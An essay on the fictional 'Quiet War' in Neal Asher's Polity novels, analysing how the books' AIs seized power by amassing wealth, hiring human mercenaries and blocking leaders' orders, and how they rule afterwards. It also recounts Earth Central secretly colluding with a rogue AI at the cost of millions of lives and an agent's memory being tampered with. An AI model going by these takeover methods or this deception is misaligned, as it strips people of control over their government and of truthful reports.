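# The Quiet War in Neal Asher's Polity novels: a largely bloodless AI takeover

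## What was the Quiet War, and how did the AIs take power?

The Quiet War is an event in the fictional history of the Polity, the interstellar society in which the British writer Neal Asher sets most of his science fiction. In it, artificial intelligences (AIs) took political and military power away from human governments and killed few people in doing so. They have ruled ever since, with an AI called Earth Central at their head. The novels mostly take place long afterwards and treat the takeover as settled history, so readers learn about it from asides, from the invented books that Asher quotes at the heads of his chapters, and from summaries he has written outside the fiction. (Paul McAuley's 2008 novel *The Quiet War* is unrelated.)

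Asher, born in Essex in 1961, began publishing stories in 1989, and two 1999 collections, *The Engineer* and *Runcible Tales*, already use the Polity setting. His first full-length novel, *Gridlinked*, followed in 2001, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Asher, Neal*. It introduced Ian Cormac, an agent of Earth Central Security (ECS), the Polity's military, police and intelligence service. Four more Cormac novels followed, ending with *Line War* (2008), and then a prequel. The Spatterjay trilogy (2002–2009) takes place centuries later, on an ocean planet whose leeches carry a virus that makes people nearly indestructible. The Transformation trilogy (2015–2017) concerns Penny Royal, an AI that went mad during a war with the Prador, hostile crab-like aliens, and Rise of the Jain (2018–2020) deals with the lethal technology of an extinct species. Asher writes in *An introduction to Neal Asher's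 Polity Universe books* that the Polity, which started in small-press short stories, grew "organically without much in the way of a plan".

### The backstory and its dates

Asher's plainest account of the sequence is a summary he wrote for his publisher's website and later reposted on his blog, The Skinner. In the early years of space travel, national governments, the governments of worlds and moons, and large corporations share the solar system. These rival "polities" employ AI "for gain". Then a scientist named Iverus Skaidon links his mind directly to an AI, the Craystein Computer, and invents faster-than-light travel through underspace (U-space) before the link kills him.

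Asher had already told that episode in *Gridlinked*, through an imaginary textbook by Ashanta Gorian. In the extract on Goodreads' *Gridlinked Quotes*, the union of man and machine lasts twenty-three minutes and yields instantaneous travel, antigravity and much else. Skaidon was fond of a nonsense poem by Edward Lear and used its words in his formulae, which is why a gateway between worlds is called a "runcible". In *Brass Man* (2005), the third Cormac novel, Asher explains why the link is lethal. The human mind gives the AI something its makers' logic never contained, perhaps imagination or perhaps psychosis, and the AI lends the human its processing power. The composite briefly outthinks everyone alive, and then the human brain burns out.

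The runcible's invention matters politically because Gorian places the mathematics and blueprints for it inside the Craystein computer itself, in a super-cooled vault under London. Logos Con Carne's *Neal Asher* (2026), a reader's overview of the series, notes that each runcible also needs an AI to operate it. Travel between the stars therefore depends on AIs from the start of the runcible age.

U-space flight sets off a diaspora in which many groups leave the solar system, usually in cryogenic storage, and found colonies. "Shortly after this", in Asher's summary, the AIs take over. A second wave of settlers then spreads through the galaxy under AI guidance and quite often runs into the first. The early settlers remain a complication for centuries. In *Line War* (Asher, 2008), a fictional commentator called Gordon traces the people who live beyond the Polity's border partly to those first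 diasporas.

The series timeline in *Polity Universe*, on the Internet Speculative Fiction Database (ISFDB), agrees with Asher's summary in outline but differs on several details.

| Event | Timeline on ISFDB | Asher's summary (undated) |
|---|---|---|
| First U-space ships | "Early" versions leave some time in 2050–2250 | They follow Skaidon's invention |
| Skaidon's link | 2190; leads to the runcible and to more efficient U-space engines | Produces U-space travel itself |
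| The Quiet War | Some time in 2050–2250 | Shortly after the first colonists leave |
| The pirate Hoop reaches the planet Spatterjay | 2130 | During the Prador war, which the timeline puts at 2310–2350 |
| Second expansion | 2260–2350, beginning with the first runcible | After the takeover |

A charitable reader can reconcile the first two rows by supposing that Skaidon improved an existing engine and that the summary simplifies. Hoop's dates are harder to reconcile, because in one version he arrives sixty years before Skaidon's discovery, and in the other he finds the planet during a war that began 180 years after that date.

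The timeline places the Quiet War only within a two-century window. If Skaidon's link dates from 2190 and the summary gives events in the right order, the takeover happened between 2190 and 2250, but the timeline alone would equally allow 2100.

In Barnes & Noble's interview *All About A.I., Sprawling Future Histories, and Dino-Men*, Asher calls avoiding continuity errors the biggest challenge of writing the Polity. He gave an example in SFFWorld's *Neal Asher Interview* (2015). *The Skinner* has complex, lifelike war drones that date from the Prador war, but the Cormac books, set between that war and *The Skinner*, have only simple ones. He had to invent a change of policy among the AIs to explain the difference. He also said that he does not plan his books and that everything happens at the keyboard. Very little should therefore be inferred from an exact date or a single adverb in one telling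 of the Quiet War.

### The passage in *Brass Man*

The fullest account of how the AIs took power is one paragraph in *Brass Man*, which is often quoted without its middle. *Quiet War*, an essay of February 2026 on AI takeover, quotes it this way. The paragraph begins by describing even the word "war" as overly dramatic for what was "more a slow usurpation of human political and military power". After an ellipsis, the public has noticed that the AIs run things better than its despised politicians did, and people are too comfortable to rebel. The shortened version makes the takeover look like a gradual drift that a contented public accepted, and the essay accordingly describes it as gradual and "mostly voluntary".

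The missing middle is about force. A longer extract, in Goodreads' *Brass Man Quotes*, supplies most of it:

1. The AIs set themselves up as corporate entities and soon became enormously rich.
2. They spent the money on mercenary armies, made up of humans.
3. National leaders who ordered a launch or an attack found that their orders "either just did not arrive, or caused nil response".
4. Leaders who ordered the destruction of the AIs found that they had no weapons, that they had no control over their surroundings, and that they faced superior forces and, "on the whole", public opinion.

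The extract opens with the word "Also", so at least one earlier step comes before these in the novel, and neither quotation includes it.

The first two steps reverse the starting position in Asher's summary, in which corporations employ AIs. The AIs become corporations and employ people. They acquire legal standing and money, which human law and markets had to grant them, before they acquire soldiers. Asher does not explain why machines would hire humans to fight for them, or what the mercenaries did once hired.

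In the third step, some orders are lost in the communications network, and others reach a weapon or crew that will not act on them. AIs in charge of both networks and weapons could cause either failure without firing a shot. The passage does not name the targets of these launches and attacks, but the leaders were probably trying to attack each other, since the orders to destroy the AIs come separately, in the next sentence. If so, the first visible effect of the AIs' interference was to halt wars between humans, and the leaders lost command of their forces before they had identified an opponent.

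By the fourth step the contest is in the open but already over, and the passage describes no battle. Asher does not explain the phrase about environments out of the leaders' control. On a space station or a domed moon, it could refer to air, power and doors, and control of those would be a considerable threat even if nobody ever acted on it.

A remark in the first chapter of *Brass Man* supports the idea that many people did not notice when the AIs took over. Cormac is aboard a modern warship that has no device for killing its own AI. According to the narration, the ship dates from after "the time of extreme paranoia about AIs taking over ... when they had". The joke seems to be that people kept fitting kill switches to prevent a takeover that had already happened.

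The paragraph reads as the work of a chronicler inside the fiction, someone who lives under the AIs and is explaining how their rule began. It has the form of an entry in a reference work, with "The Quiet War" as its headword. Another extract on the same Goodreads page, headed "Sins of the father", has the same form, and its narrator writes of "we humans" as the parents of AI. Asher opens the first chapter with a quotation from *How It Is*, a book by the same Gordon who appears in *Line War*, so Gordon may have written the Quiet War entry too. Goodreads credits it only to Asher, however, and the essay does the same.

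Such chroniclers tend to approve. One in *Gridlinked* writes that "right-thinking people" would agree that humans "are not to be trusted with our own destiny". Asher may share some of that opinion, but the entry is best read as a history written under the winning side, which makes its mention of the mercenaries more striking.

### Usurpation or coup?

Asher describes the takeover differently in his summary, which he wrote more than a decade after *Brass Man* (the summary covers the Rise of the Jain trilogy, which began in 2018). There, the AIs "decide enough is enough and firmly take over" in what he calls a "relatively bloodless coup".

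The two accounts differ most obviously in speed. The *Brass Man* entry describes a slow usurpation with no single date, while the summary describes a coup soon after the colonists' departure. But the entry's version is faster than its opening suggests, since the AIs get rich "soon" and the public does not take very long to accept them. The two versions fit together tolerably well if the AIs spent years gathering money, soldiers and control of communications, and then used them all within a short period. On that reading, the summary describes only the final stage of the process that the novel describes in full. Asher never says this, and given his working habits, he may have remembered the event differently.

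The accounts are harder to reconcile on the AIs' intent. The entry in *Brass Man* lists what the AIs did but gives no reason for it. They must have had a purpose in hiring an army, but it could have formed gradually and differed from one AI to another. The summary describes the AIs as deciding to act, apparently together and out of exasperation, but does not specify what exasperated them. Human warfare is the most likely cause, because the summary mentions the rival polities just before this and the blocked launches in *Brass Man* would fit. The version on the publisher's site gives no motive, saying only that the AIs "take over" in their coup. Fans have offered their own explanation. *The Polity*, a page on the wiki TV Tropes, describes the corporate wars that drove early space colonisation as one world war and the Quiet War as another, which governments and AIs fought in the manner of the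 Cold War. It adds that characters often cite the two as proof that humans govern badly.

The summary does not address consent. The *Brass Man* entry does, and it does not support "mostly voluntary". The leaders did not consent, since they ordered the AIs' destruction. The general population approved "on the whole", but the entry presents that approval as an obstacle the leaders met, and it mentions no vote, treaty or formal transfer of office. A Kara.Reviews review of *The Line of Polity* describes the AIs as ruling "not because they conquered us but because they're just better at it". In the *Brass Man* entry, they were better at ruling and also had the armies.

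*Line War* shows the same procedure on a small scale, long after the Quiet War. The two million people of the planet Klurhammon do not want a runcible, but according to the narration, "It was not their decision to make". The Polity installs one anyway, and the AI that operates it in effect becomes the planet's governor. People stop objecting once the crowds of visitors they feared fail to appear and profits from exports rise. As in the Quiet War, the AI gains control through infrastructure before people accept it.

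The phrase "relatively bloodless" doesn't specify what the war is being compared with, and none of these accounts gives a death toll. Logos Con Carne takes the name "Quiet War" to mean that very few people died, because AIs already controlled nearly everything. That is a fair inference from the intercepted orders, though "relatively" implies that some people did die. Asher does not say who they were, but they might have been mercenaries, soldiers who stayed loyal to their governments, leaders who refused to give up, or people on stations where the systems changed hands.

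A takeover could also kill many people and still be called quiet by the standards of these books. The Prador war kills billions. In the opening chapter of *Brass Man*, Cormac goes over the death toll from his last mission, which is more than 823,000 in one community alone. Earth Central's senior agent, Horace Blegg, calls the mission's conclusion "satisfactory" and tells him to count the lives saved.

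A citizen of the Polity might not know either. In *Line War*, the only conflict Gordon can think of that has been classed as more than a border war is the war with the Prador. He has heard rumours of others, but "the details are never very clear", and he wonders whether they are only myths.

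## How do the AIs govern, and how benevolent are they?

Under Earth Central, lesser AIs run the separate parts of the Polity. The runcible AI that governs Klurhammon is named after the planet and controls its orbital weapons as well as the gateway. Some AIs have wider powers. In *Line War*, Jerusalem, the AI that controls a giant ship of the same name, fortifies a planetary system, partly by withholding energy that had been used to terraform a cold planet.

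Warships also have AIs, and humans have lost authority aboard them. The Occam Razor had a human captain who linked his mind to the ship's AI. The more modern Jack Ketch, the ship without a kill switch in Asher's *Brass Man*, "took no orders from any human captain".

ECS enforces what the AIs decide. Its forces include humans, armed drones and androids called Golem, and even Cormac works within limits that an AI sets. When the AI Jerusalem sends him to Klurhammon in *Line War*, it is courteous and explains itself when he presses, but it grants very little of what he asks for. He asks to pick his own team and learns that Jerusalem has already notified the people available. He asks for a ship, and Jerusalem has already prepared one whose AI he distrusts. He wants to bring Mika, a scientist and his lover, but Jerusalem refuses because she is the best person it has for dealing with the alien entity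 Dragon, and because her presence would "constrain" him.

Publishers Weekly's reviewer of Asher's *Brass Man* wrote that humans have considerable freedom, but the AIs make all the important decisions. Nobody votes in any of these scenes, sometimes because there is no time. When an alien warship appears beside a cargo hauler in *Line War*, the hauler's AI accelerates so hard that it expects to kill some of the crew, because staying put could kill them all. The warship destroys the hauler anyway. Haste does not explain Klurhammon's unwanted runcible, which arrived twenty years before anyone attacked the place. Asher may not have worked out the institutions. Healey (2008), in *Line War by Neal Asher*, found the social background to the Polity's worlds "almost non-existent", so there could be ballots somewhere out of view, but if so, they did not keep the runcible off Klurhammon.

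Lesser AIs have no visible vote either, though they can refuse an instruction. As the same warship closes on Klurhammon, Earth Central tells the governing AI to leave at once. The AI could escape by firing itself into space from a rail gun, but it replies that it will stay and do what it can for the inhabitants. It broadcasts a warning to run and hide and fires its weak weapons at the enemy, but dies within seconds.

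In private life, citizens do much as they like. They trade, travel and alter their bodies. Cormac finds that an average of 46 per cent of people across the Polity had hardware fitted to their brains until about four years before *Line War*, and 62 per cent more recently in his own quadrant. Mika has chosen not to have any. Klurhammon's farmers remain unsociable after the runcible arrives, and nobody forces them to change. People can evidently leave, too, since the commentator Gordon mentions continuous emigration across the border by humans and AIs, some of them fleeing something.

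### A utopia seen from its border

In a 2017 interview, which he later posted on his blog, The Skinner, Asher says that the Polity books are utopian even though the action usually takes place at the border. He describes a society that has no shortage of resources and has cured all human ills, where people could live forever and the AIs in charge are benevolent. He contrasts it with his Owner trilogy, which he calls dystopian because the state there controls every detail of how people live, including how they think.

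The novels support the medical claims. In *Brass Man*, Cormac is about eighty, and his brain constantly replaces its dying nerve cells. Horace Blegg tells him that immortality is now possible for all humans. People generally choose to look as if they are in their twenties. They can also survive the loss of their bodies if their minds have been recorded. *The Agent Cormac series* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2025), a review of the whole sequence, describes this as a problem for the plots, since it is hard to worry about characters who are in danger only because they were too lazy to take backups.

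Long life and plenty do not solve everything. According to the Kara.Reviews review of *The Line of Polity*, crime, hatred and jealousy survive under the AIs, although the government is far more unified and stable than a human one. In Asher's summary of *The Skinner*, Erlin, an immortal and one of the main characters in the Spatterjay trilogy, travels to the planet Spatterjay to find a reason to keep living. Blegg expects many immortals to "simply stagnate".

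Readers have to take Asher's word for much of the comfort inside the Polity, because he spends far more pages on the frontier. SelfAwarePatterns' *Recommendation Dark Intelligence* (2017) notes that most of the action in *Dark Intelligence* (2015) takes place outside the Polity. A thriller writer's choice of setting makes any government look worse than it normally would. But the AIs who provide the peace and plenty also decide what happens at the border, and their conduct there is fair evidence of what they are like.

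### The Polity and the Culture

Critics usually compare the Polity with the Culture, Iain M. Banks's fictional society, in which very capable AIs called Minds look after humans who have everything they need. SF Encyclopedia lists the Culture as an influence that Asher's work clearly acknowledges. The Bookbag's reviewer of *Polity Agent* (2006), the fourth Cormac novel, also saw a strong resemblance and pointed out that Asher's printed acknowledgement credits Banks only for the drones.

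Russell Letson, who has reviewed Asher for the magazine Locus, at first thought the Polity very similar to Iain M. Banks's Culture. Both are star-spanning civilisations without scarcity, run by AIs on behalf of citizens freed by technology from most of the limits of biology. In both, someone has to deal with a dangerous galaxy outside. In *Russell Letson Reviews War Bodies by Neal Asher*, he recalls noticing a different political flavour a few books in. Asher's universe is bleaker, and managing it requires "a quite troubling degree of ruthlessness and moral flexibility" from the AIs. Starburst's *Book Review* of *Dark Intelligence* similarly recommends the novel to people who find the Culture a bit too jolly.

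The Polity is also more openly hierarchical than Banks's Culture. The Culture's Minds have no chief and it has almost no laws, whereas the Polity has a ruler, a penal code and a security service with a chain of command. SF Encyclopedia calls the Polity an "imperium", and Vector's review of *The Technician* calls it a space empire. Banks's Minds can be devious too, and they have a covert service, Special Circumstances, for interfering in other societies. Some of the difference may therefore lie in how frankly each author describes the power his AIs hold.

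### Punishment, agents and acceptable losses

According to the narration of *Brass Man*, the Polity's AIs normally apply the law "harshly and without favour", but Earth Central makes an exception for John Stanton. Stanton, a mercenary killer, used to work for Arian Pelter, a Separatist (someone who wants their world to leave the Polity). Cormac hunted Pelter down and killed him. Stanton perhaps deserved to die too, but he has since taken risks on the Polity's side, so Earth Central arranges for nobody to be looking when he and his wife fly away. Asher mentions no court for either man.

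AIs can earn the same leniency. The ship King of Hearts once went rogue, then changed its mind and rescued Cormac. In *Line War*, Jerusalem has had the ship refitted and assigns it to him. Such mercy is better than none, but it seems to depend on how useful the offender has been.

Readers tend to see Cormac as a futuristic James Bond, as one Goodreads reviewer puts it, and he has Bond's freedom to kill. He also makes decisions on a scale that Bond never faces. At the start of *Brass Man*, he is troubled by the deaths in Elysium, a community outside the Polity. Skellor, a scientist armed with Jain technology, had captured the ship Occam Razor and was about to slaughter millions on the planet Masada. Cormac and Stanton lured him to Elysium, where the ruler, Dreyden, turned giant ore-smelting mirrors on the ship. Cormac knew the danger to the inhabitants and judged the risk worth taking.

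Blegg's count of lives saved depends on his claim that Skellor would have killed everyone in the Masadan system and then continued. That is a good argument, and Cormac accepts it, regretting only that he misjudged Skellor. But when Cormac asks what was so satisfactory about the outcome, Blegg first says that Masada and Elysium are now both under Polity control. Dreyden had tried to keep the Polity's rescuers out of Elysium and had threatened them with his mirrors, but the damage was too great for him to hold out. A year later he is "just a businessman". The Polity's help saved lives, but a Polity agent had brought the disaster to Elysium without asking anyone there, and Elysium lost its independence as a result.

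*War Bodies* (2023), set late in the Prador war, has a similar arrangement. The Polity's AIs rediscover an isolated world of cyborgs who dislike AI. According to Letson, the AIs set out to undermine the world's regime so they can send an army of its people to drive the Prador off another planet. The young man who leads that army gains complete control over his soldiers' behaviour and loyalty while the AIs observe and guide him.

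The harshest verdict comes from a reviewer of *Gridlinked* on *Books* (2010), a review site hosted by the University of York, who called the Polity "fascist, AI-dominated, all-controlling, mind-wiping". The reviewer thought Asher had to make his terrorist one-dimensionally evil so that such a state would look like the good side. "Fascist" and "all-controlling" are hard to reconcile with a government that leaves Klurhammon's farmers mostly alone. The charge of mind-wiping has more support. In *Brass Man*, Cormac wonders whether he can trust his own memory of events, because Blegg, Earth Central's most senior agent, has "screwed with" his mind before. Blegg assures him that these memories are true but does not deny the earlier interference. Asher considered the Owner trilogy a dystopia partly because of its control over thought, which Blegg has apparently practised on a colleague.

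### Minds made for war

The Prador war also did a good deal of damage to the Polity's AIs. The Prador attacked a society that travelled mostly by runcible and had too few ships to fight them. The Polity survived because it had AI and the Prador did not, and it used that advantage to build warships and drones in enormous factory stations. Each of these machines had a mind that the Polity had made for fighting.

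Peace does not suit all the AIs. Arach, the spider-shaped drone who accompanies Cormac in *Line War*, switches himself off out of boredom and does a little dance on the carpet when he hears of an attack. Asher treats this as comedy, and Arach is loyal, but Asher's summary of the Cormac novels also describes "disenfranchised" drones and warships that have come to hold humanity in contempt. He does not explain the word, which could mean that they lost political rights but more likely means that the Polity had no further use for them.

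Penny Royal went mad in the war because of what Asher calls "orders no soldier should be forced to obey", and its mind broke up into a swarm. It became a criminal that offered, for a price, to transform people into their ideal selves, and turned them into something grotesque instead. By the time of the Transformation trilogy it may be sane again and trying to atone, while the Brockle, a dangerous forensic AI, hunts it. AIs are subjects of the Polity too, which discussions of how well they treat humans can overlook. Penny Royal's commanders gave it the order even though it had a conscience, or something near enough to one for the order to break it.

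Rogue AIs are common in the series. Letson (2019), in *Russell Letson Reviews The Warship by Neal Asher*, describes many AIs and war drones that have escaped their design constraints and turned rogue, mad or independent, including a black-ops attack ship. In *Brass Man*, according to the Publishers Weekly review, several powerful AIs plot to obtain Jain technology even if it means the end of the human race. The governing AIs in these books are individuals, and some of them would be glad to see humans gone.

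Erebus is the worst of them. It began as the AI of the Trafalgar, a dreadnought that deserted after the war and took other AIs with it, some against their will. It then merged with its companions and with Jain technology, renamed itself, and acquired a fleet of tens of thousands of ships. Its attack on the Polity is the main subject of *Line War*.

### What Earth Central did in *Line War*

Early in the novel, Cormac is uneasy about his own side. Erebus ambushed a Polity fleet but failed to follow up, and the AIs have only reacted since. He thinks superintelligent beings ought to be hunting the enemy, and "almost instinctively" he keeps the thought from Mika. When he asks Jerusalem for its assessment, it says the AIs are puzzled. When he offers to investigate some objects that have appeared in a nearby asteroid field, it tells him firmly there is no need. News of the raid on Klurhammon arrives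 just as he is getting restless, which strikes him as "rather too convenient".

Cormac's suspicions turn out to be justified. According to Bookstooge, a pseudonymous reviewer on LibraryThing, he concludes from the clues that the Polity's chief AI colluded with Erebus from the time Erebus first found Jain nodes, the seeds from which Jain technology grows. (The reviewer writes "ECS" but evidently means Earth Central.) The AI's justification was that humanity was stagnating. Cormac kills it, and a submind, a subordinate part of the same intelligence, takes over, knowing that he may come back if it ever goes that far out of bounds.

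A 2009 review of Asher's novel on the site KIWIreviews supports the outline. Its writer, Karl, describes Earth Central and Jerusalem as conspiring, "either together or separately", to manipulate events around Erebus. If Jerusalem was involved, its puzzlement in the first chapter was probably a lie. The two reviewers differ on how Erebus got the Jain technology. Bookstooge says Erebus found the nodes, while Karl refers to the technology that "it was given". On either account, Earth Central knew about the danger long before the war and chose not to stop it. That is a terrible thing for a ruler to do, and it would be worse if Earth Central had also armed the attacker.

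Asher set up Earth Central's motive three years before *Line War*, in *Brass Man*, where Blegg remarks on immortals who stagnate and Cormac already suspects him of being a mouthpiece for Earth Central. The rise in augmentation also looks different in retrospect, because it would have suited an AI that wanted humans to change. The number of people fitting hardware to their brains began to climb after a disaster depopulated the world of Samarkand. It rose sharply after an entire arcology, a city in a single structure, was destroyed to contain Jain technology on the planet Coloron. Cormac attributes the rise to fear and distrusts people's readiness to abandon their humanity. Jon Courtenay Grimwood, in GamesRadar+'s *BOOK REVIEW Line War*, takes one of the book's questions to be whether a civilisation that fights against becoming something else destroys itself anyway, and Earth Central seems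 to have decided that it does.

Nobody has an exact count of the dead. According to the publisher's synopsis of Asher's novel, Erebus kills millions on Klurhammon, although the planet has only two million people. Bookstooge's estimate for the whole war is "millions and possibly billions". The scale matters less than Earth Central's reasoning. At Elysium, Cormac risked some lives because many more people were about to die. Earth Central accepted deaths on a similar or greater scale to improve the survivors, by a standard it had set itself. A Goodreads reviewer noted that the book tests "the greatest good for the greatest number" against decisions that could sacrifice a couple of solar systems. Most utilitarians would want far better odds than Earth Central had, since Erebus intended to win and nearly did.

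The novel condemns Earth Central to the extent that its hero, Cormac, executes it. Earth Central reminded Grimwood of a film villain stroking his white cat. SelfAwarePatterns took a milder view, that the ending shows the AIs, as extensions of humanity, to have many of humanity's faults. But Cormac leaves the form of government alone. Another AI, made from the old one, replaces it with the same powers, and the only new restraint is the threat that Cormac will assassinate it. Another LibraryThing reviewer loved the idea of Cormac as a bogeyman who keeps Earth Central honest. That threat is a poor substitute for a constitution, and it lasts only as long as Cormac does. The public can't restrain Earth Central in his place if a further reviewer on the site is right that the Polity's people will never know how much they nearly lost.

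Asher still described the AIs as benevolent in 2017, nine years after he published this ending. He may have been comparing them with human politicians, or thinking of AIs like the one that stayed behind on Klurhammon. Earth Central may also have meant well throughout, since an AI that cared nothing for humanity would hardly have worried about human stagnation, but its good intentions did not protect the people on Klurhammon.

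## Why do people accept AI rule, and who resists it?

The *Brass Man* entry on the Quiet War ends with three reasons why the public went along with it. People had a "long-established tradition" of contempt for their human leaders. They soon realised that the AIs "were better at running everything". And it is very hard to rouse people to revolution when they are "extremely comfortable and well off". *Quiet War* quotes these lines together, but they are quite different claims about politics, and the one about comfort doesn't describe acceptance.

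Contempt for politicians is common in democracies, but it usually makes voters want different politicians and rarely makes them want to abolish elections. For contempt to help the AIs, people also had to despise self-government, or at least value it so little that they would give it up. The tradition of contempt was also old, so people had presumably put up with leaders they despised for generations without doing much about it. Contempt may only have made them indifferent when the AIs removed those leaders, but by then the AIs needed nothing more. AIs that could stop a launch order from arriving might also have been able to influence what the public heard about whoever gave it, though Asher does not suggest that they did.

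The claim about competence requires more, because people must have seen both kinds of government at work, agree roughly on what a government is for, and be able to check the results. They can check whether wars stop and runcibles work, but not what Earth Central hides from them, including its dealings with Erebus. According to TV Tropes, many people also believe that the Prador war never happened. The AIs evidently let them say so, which is to the AIs' credit, but people who can't agree on whether their biggest war took place are poorly placed to judge who governs better. Competence doesn't settle who should rule, either, since people can think the AIs far more capable and still expect to be asked for their consent, as a patient does before surgery.

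Comfort explains why people don't rebel, but it would do so equally well under a rich and wicked government. The explanation also works only if comfort is widespread and revolts come mainly from hardship. The second condition is doubtful, since plenty of real revolutionaries have been lawyers and landowners. Fear could also keep people from rebelling. According to TV Tropes, even constables on backwater Polity planets carry more firepower on their belts than most terrorist cells own, and a discontented citizen who knew that might well do nothing.

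### The Separatists

Some people still fight AI rule. The Separatists want to secede, a more modest aim than restoring human government everywhere, but they pursue it by terrorism, according to *The Ever Expanding Polity* (Asher, 2020). Their movement's home is the planet Cheyne III, where *Gridlinked* introduces Arian Pelter and his sister Angelina.

Cormac has infiltrated their group by becoming Angelina's lover. The Pelters grow suspicious, mainly because years of direct connection to the AI network have left him oddly inhuman. Cormac then kills Angelina and disposes of her body at sea. Arian recovers the headless corpse. He has an augmentation fitted to his head, takes the deranged android Mr Crane out of storage, and follows Cormac from world to world until Cormac shoots him on the planet Viridian.

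Very little of this would help Cheyne III secede. Pelter wants revenge, and the synopsis on the book site Worlds Without End calls him a "vicious psychopath". But an undercover government agent seduced his sister and then killed her without a trial, which is a real grievance that another novelist might have used to build a case for secession.

Asher gave Pelter a lot of room partly because the book was too short. He told Fantasy Book Critic that his first version of *Gridlinked* ran to only 65,000 words, and that a reader for Macmillan suggested expanding the villain's plotline. Asher had already been considering this because he found the villain too simple. The expansion evidently did little to develop Pelter's politics, and the reviewer on the University of York's site still found him one-dimensional.

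Later Separatists fare no better. Kara.Reviews describes Skellor as an ordinary biophysicist with Separatist leanings who cannot carry out his grand plans until he finds Jain technology, which corrupts him. TV Tropes notes that Separatists are often puppets of its users. It names Pelter as a rare exception, but even he learns where to find Cormac from the alien Dragon, through the hardware in his head. Cormac would find it much harder to justify shooting a Separatist who campaigned peacefully for a referendum, and readers would find it harder to dismiss one.

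### Masada

The Polity's AI rule looks most appealing beside the government of Masada, the planet at the centre of *The Line of Polity* (2003), which lies just beyond the border. A religious regime called the Theocracy rules Masada from habitats in orbit, while the common people work as slaves on the surface. According to the publisher's synopsis, the rulers punish transgressions with laser strikes, and anyone who leaves the compounds dies in a toxic wilderness full of predators. The ruler, the Hierarch, can send commands directly to his troops through their augmentations. Kara.Reviews describes how he starts to imagine the whole Theocracy as one mind, his own.

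According to TV Tropes, the Polity officially does not interfere with other governments. But its citizens may arm foreign rebels as long as the equipment isn't military grade, and some quasi-legal groups exist solely to force the Polity to step in and absorb planets. This policy suits the AIs because private citizens can still start annexations. On Masada, barely trained rebels beat the Theocracy's forces with equipment that is unrestricted inside the Polity. Much of their advantage came from the autodoc, a small machine that reattaches limbs and performs life-saving surgery within minutes.

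The rebels wanted to be rid of the Theocracy, but they didn't necessarily want AIs to govern them. Given the chance, they might have preferred to form a decent government of their own. Masada shows that AI rule is better than slavery, but most of Asher's readers live in ordinary, imperfect democracies, and they can't infer much from Masada about whether AI rule would be better than what they have.

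### Can a world leave?

According to TV Tropes, two planets have resigned from the Polity, and humans took charge of both. The first became a theocracy, immediately used an antimatter weapon on a Polity city, and was destroyed in return. The second rejoined 80 years later as a world of "tribal primitives". The wiki does not name the novels or explain how a planet resigns, so this is a fan's recollection and deserves some caution.

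If it is right, worlds can leave, and the Polity let at least one go in peace. That makes terrorism on Cheyne III harder to excuse, because the Separatists' real obstacle may have been neighbours who wanted to stay. But the right to leave could also come with conditions that few worlds could meet.

A world that expelled its AIs would lose its runcible, the trade that depends on it, and possibly much of its medicine. The second planet may have declined more because it had become so dependent on AIs than because humans govern badly. Asher mentions no attempt by Klurhammon to leave the Polity over its unwanted runcible.

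Asher describes Spatterjay as a ward of the Polity, outside it but under its protection. Klurhammon's farmers and some Separatists might have liked that arrangement.

Individuals can leave more easily, since emigration across the border never stops. Staying in a country is weak evidence of consent if leaving is impossible. The philosopher David Hume made this point in 1748 with the example of a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority merely by declining to jump into the sea. Unlike Hume's passenger, Polity citizens have ships of their own and somewhere to go, although they could end up somewhere as bad as Masada.

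### Consent, approval and habit

People consent to a government, in the ordinary sense, when they agree to it beforehand, know roughly what they are agreeing to, and could refuse. They can also come to approve of a government after it is in place. The absence of revolt shows neither consent nor approval, because people may be holding back only because they don't expect to win.

The AIs took power in the Quiet War without asking for people's consent. People did approve of their rule, if the chronicler in *Brass Man* is right that they thought the AIs better at running things. His remark about comfort describes only the absence of revolt, which he treats as the same thing as approval.

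Later approval could become closer to consent if people had a regular way to withdraw it, but they don't seem to have one. TV Tropes describes the Polity as a democracy only for a few of its ruling AIs, who vote when Earth Central chooses to let them.

The approval itself may also be suspect. People often stop wanting what they cannot have, a pattern philosophers call adaptive preference. This weakens any argument from acceptance, because a ruler can take something away, wait, and then cite people's contentment as proof that they never needed it. Someone born long after the Quiet War might sincerely find the idea of voting tedious, but that would be weak evidence that people don't need a vote. People old enough to remember life before AI rule would make better witnesses. Horace Blegg, who supposedly survived the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, is not an independent one, because according to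 TV Tropes he turns out to be Earth Central's own avatar.

Augmentation may also lead people to accept AI rule, because those who rely on AIs to think are unlikely to want to live without them. A gridlink, the implant that connects Cormac directly to the AIs, is addictive, and according to TV Tropes its users come to depend on AI help and neglect the outside world. But the rules require users to disconnect after a few years, and in *Gridlinked* Blegg advises Cormac to give up his link because it is dehumanising him. The limit and the advice both suggest that the AIs want more than docile subjects.

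On Klurhammon, too, people seem to have accepted the runcible for good reasons, because their fears about it proved wrong. They did not change their habits to suit the AI. Still, the runcible would probably have stayed even if their fears had been justified.

It is condescending to put all approval of a government down to adapted preferences when informed people who are free to leave have approved of it for centuries. People who grow up in democracies learn to like elections in much the same way. Approval should count for more when people are freer and better informed. Individuals in the Polity are fairly free to leave, though whole worlds are perhaps less so. The AIs do badly on keeping people informed, since Earth Central concealed its part in a war and Blegg has tampered with Cormac's mind. Citizens' approval is therefore decent evidence about daily life under the AIs, which they know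 at first hand, but much weaker evidence that the AIs should have the final say over everything.

### Is the story loaded?

Asher decides how every rival to the Polity turns out, and nearly all of them turn out badly. A Theocracy rules Masada, and the two planets that left the Polity ended in destruction and barbarism. In *War Bodies*, the Cyberat left Earth long ago to evolve together with machines, and according to Pan Macmillan, a powerful dictator named Castron now leads them. TV Tropes accuses Asher of repeatedly arguing that an AI dictatorship is better than anything humans run.

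Some of this reflects the taste of Asher, who told Fantasy Book Critic that his favourite among his own short stories gave him "the opportunity to give religion a kicking". Theocracies make convenient villains for that purpose. The novels also don't always favour the AIs. Klurhammon apparently managed well enough before it had an AI governor, and Earth Central commits the worst betrayal in *Line War*. But none of these rivals resembles a free and prosperous human democracy, and a neighbouring one would test the Polity much harder than Masada does.

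Asher's own politics help to explain the pattern, and the contempt for leaders in *Brass Man* is recognisably his. In *SFX Interview*, he calls himself a libertarian in the "classic liberal" sense, who wants as much liberty as possible and as little government as necessary. He says that Britain's two main parties both look like Orwell's pigs, full of career politicians cut off from reality by salaries, pensions and privilege. In an interview with GamesRadar+, he also complained of corrupt politicians, nepotism and "idiot red tape" in Greece, where he spent much of his time.

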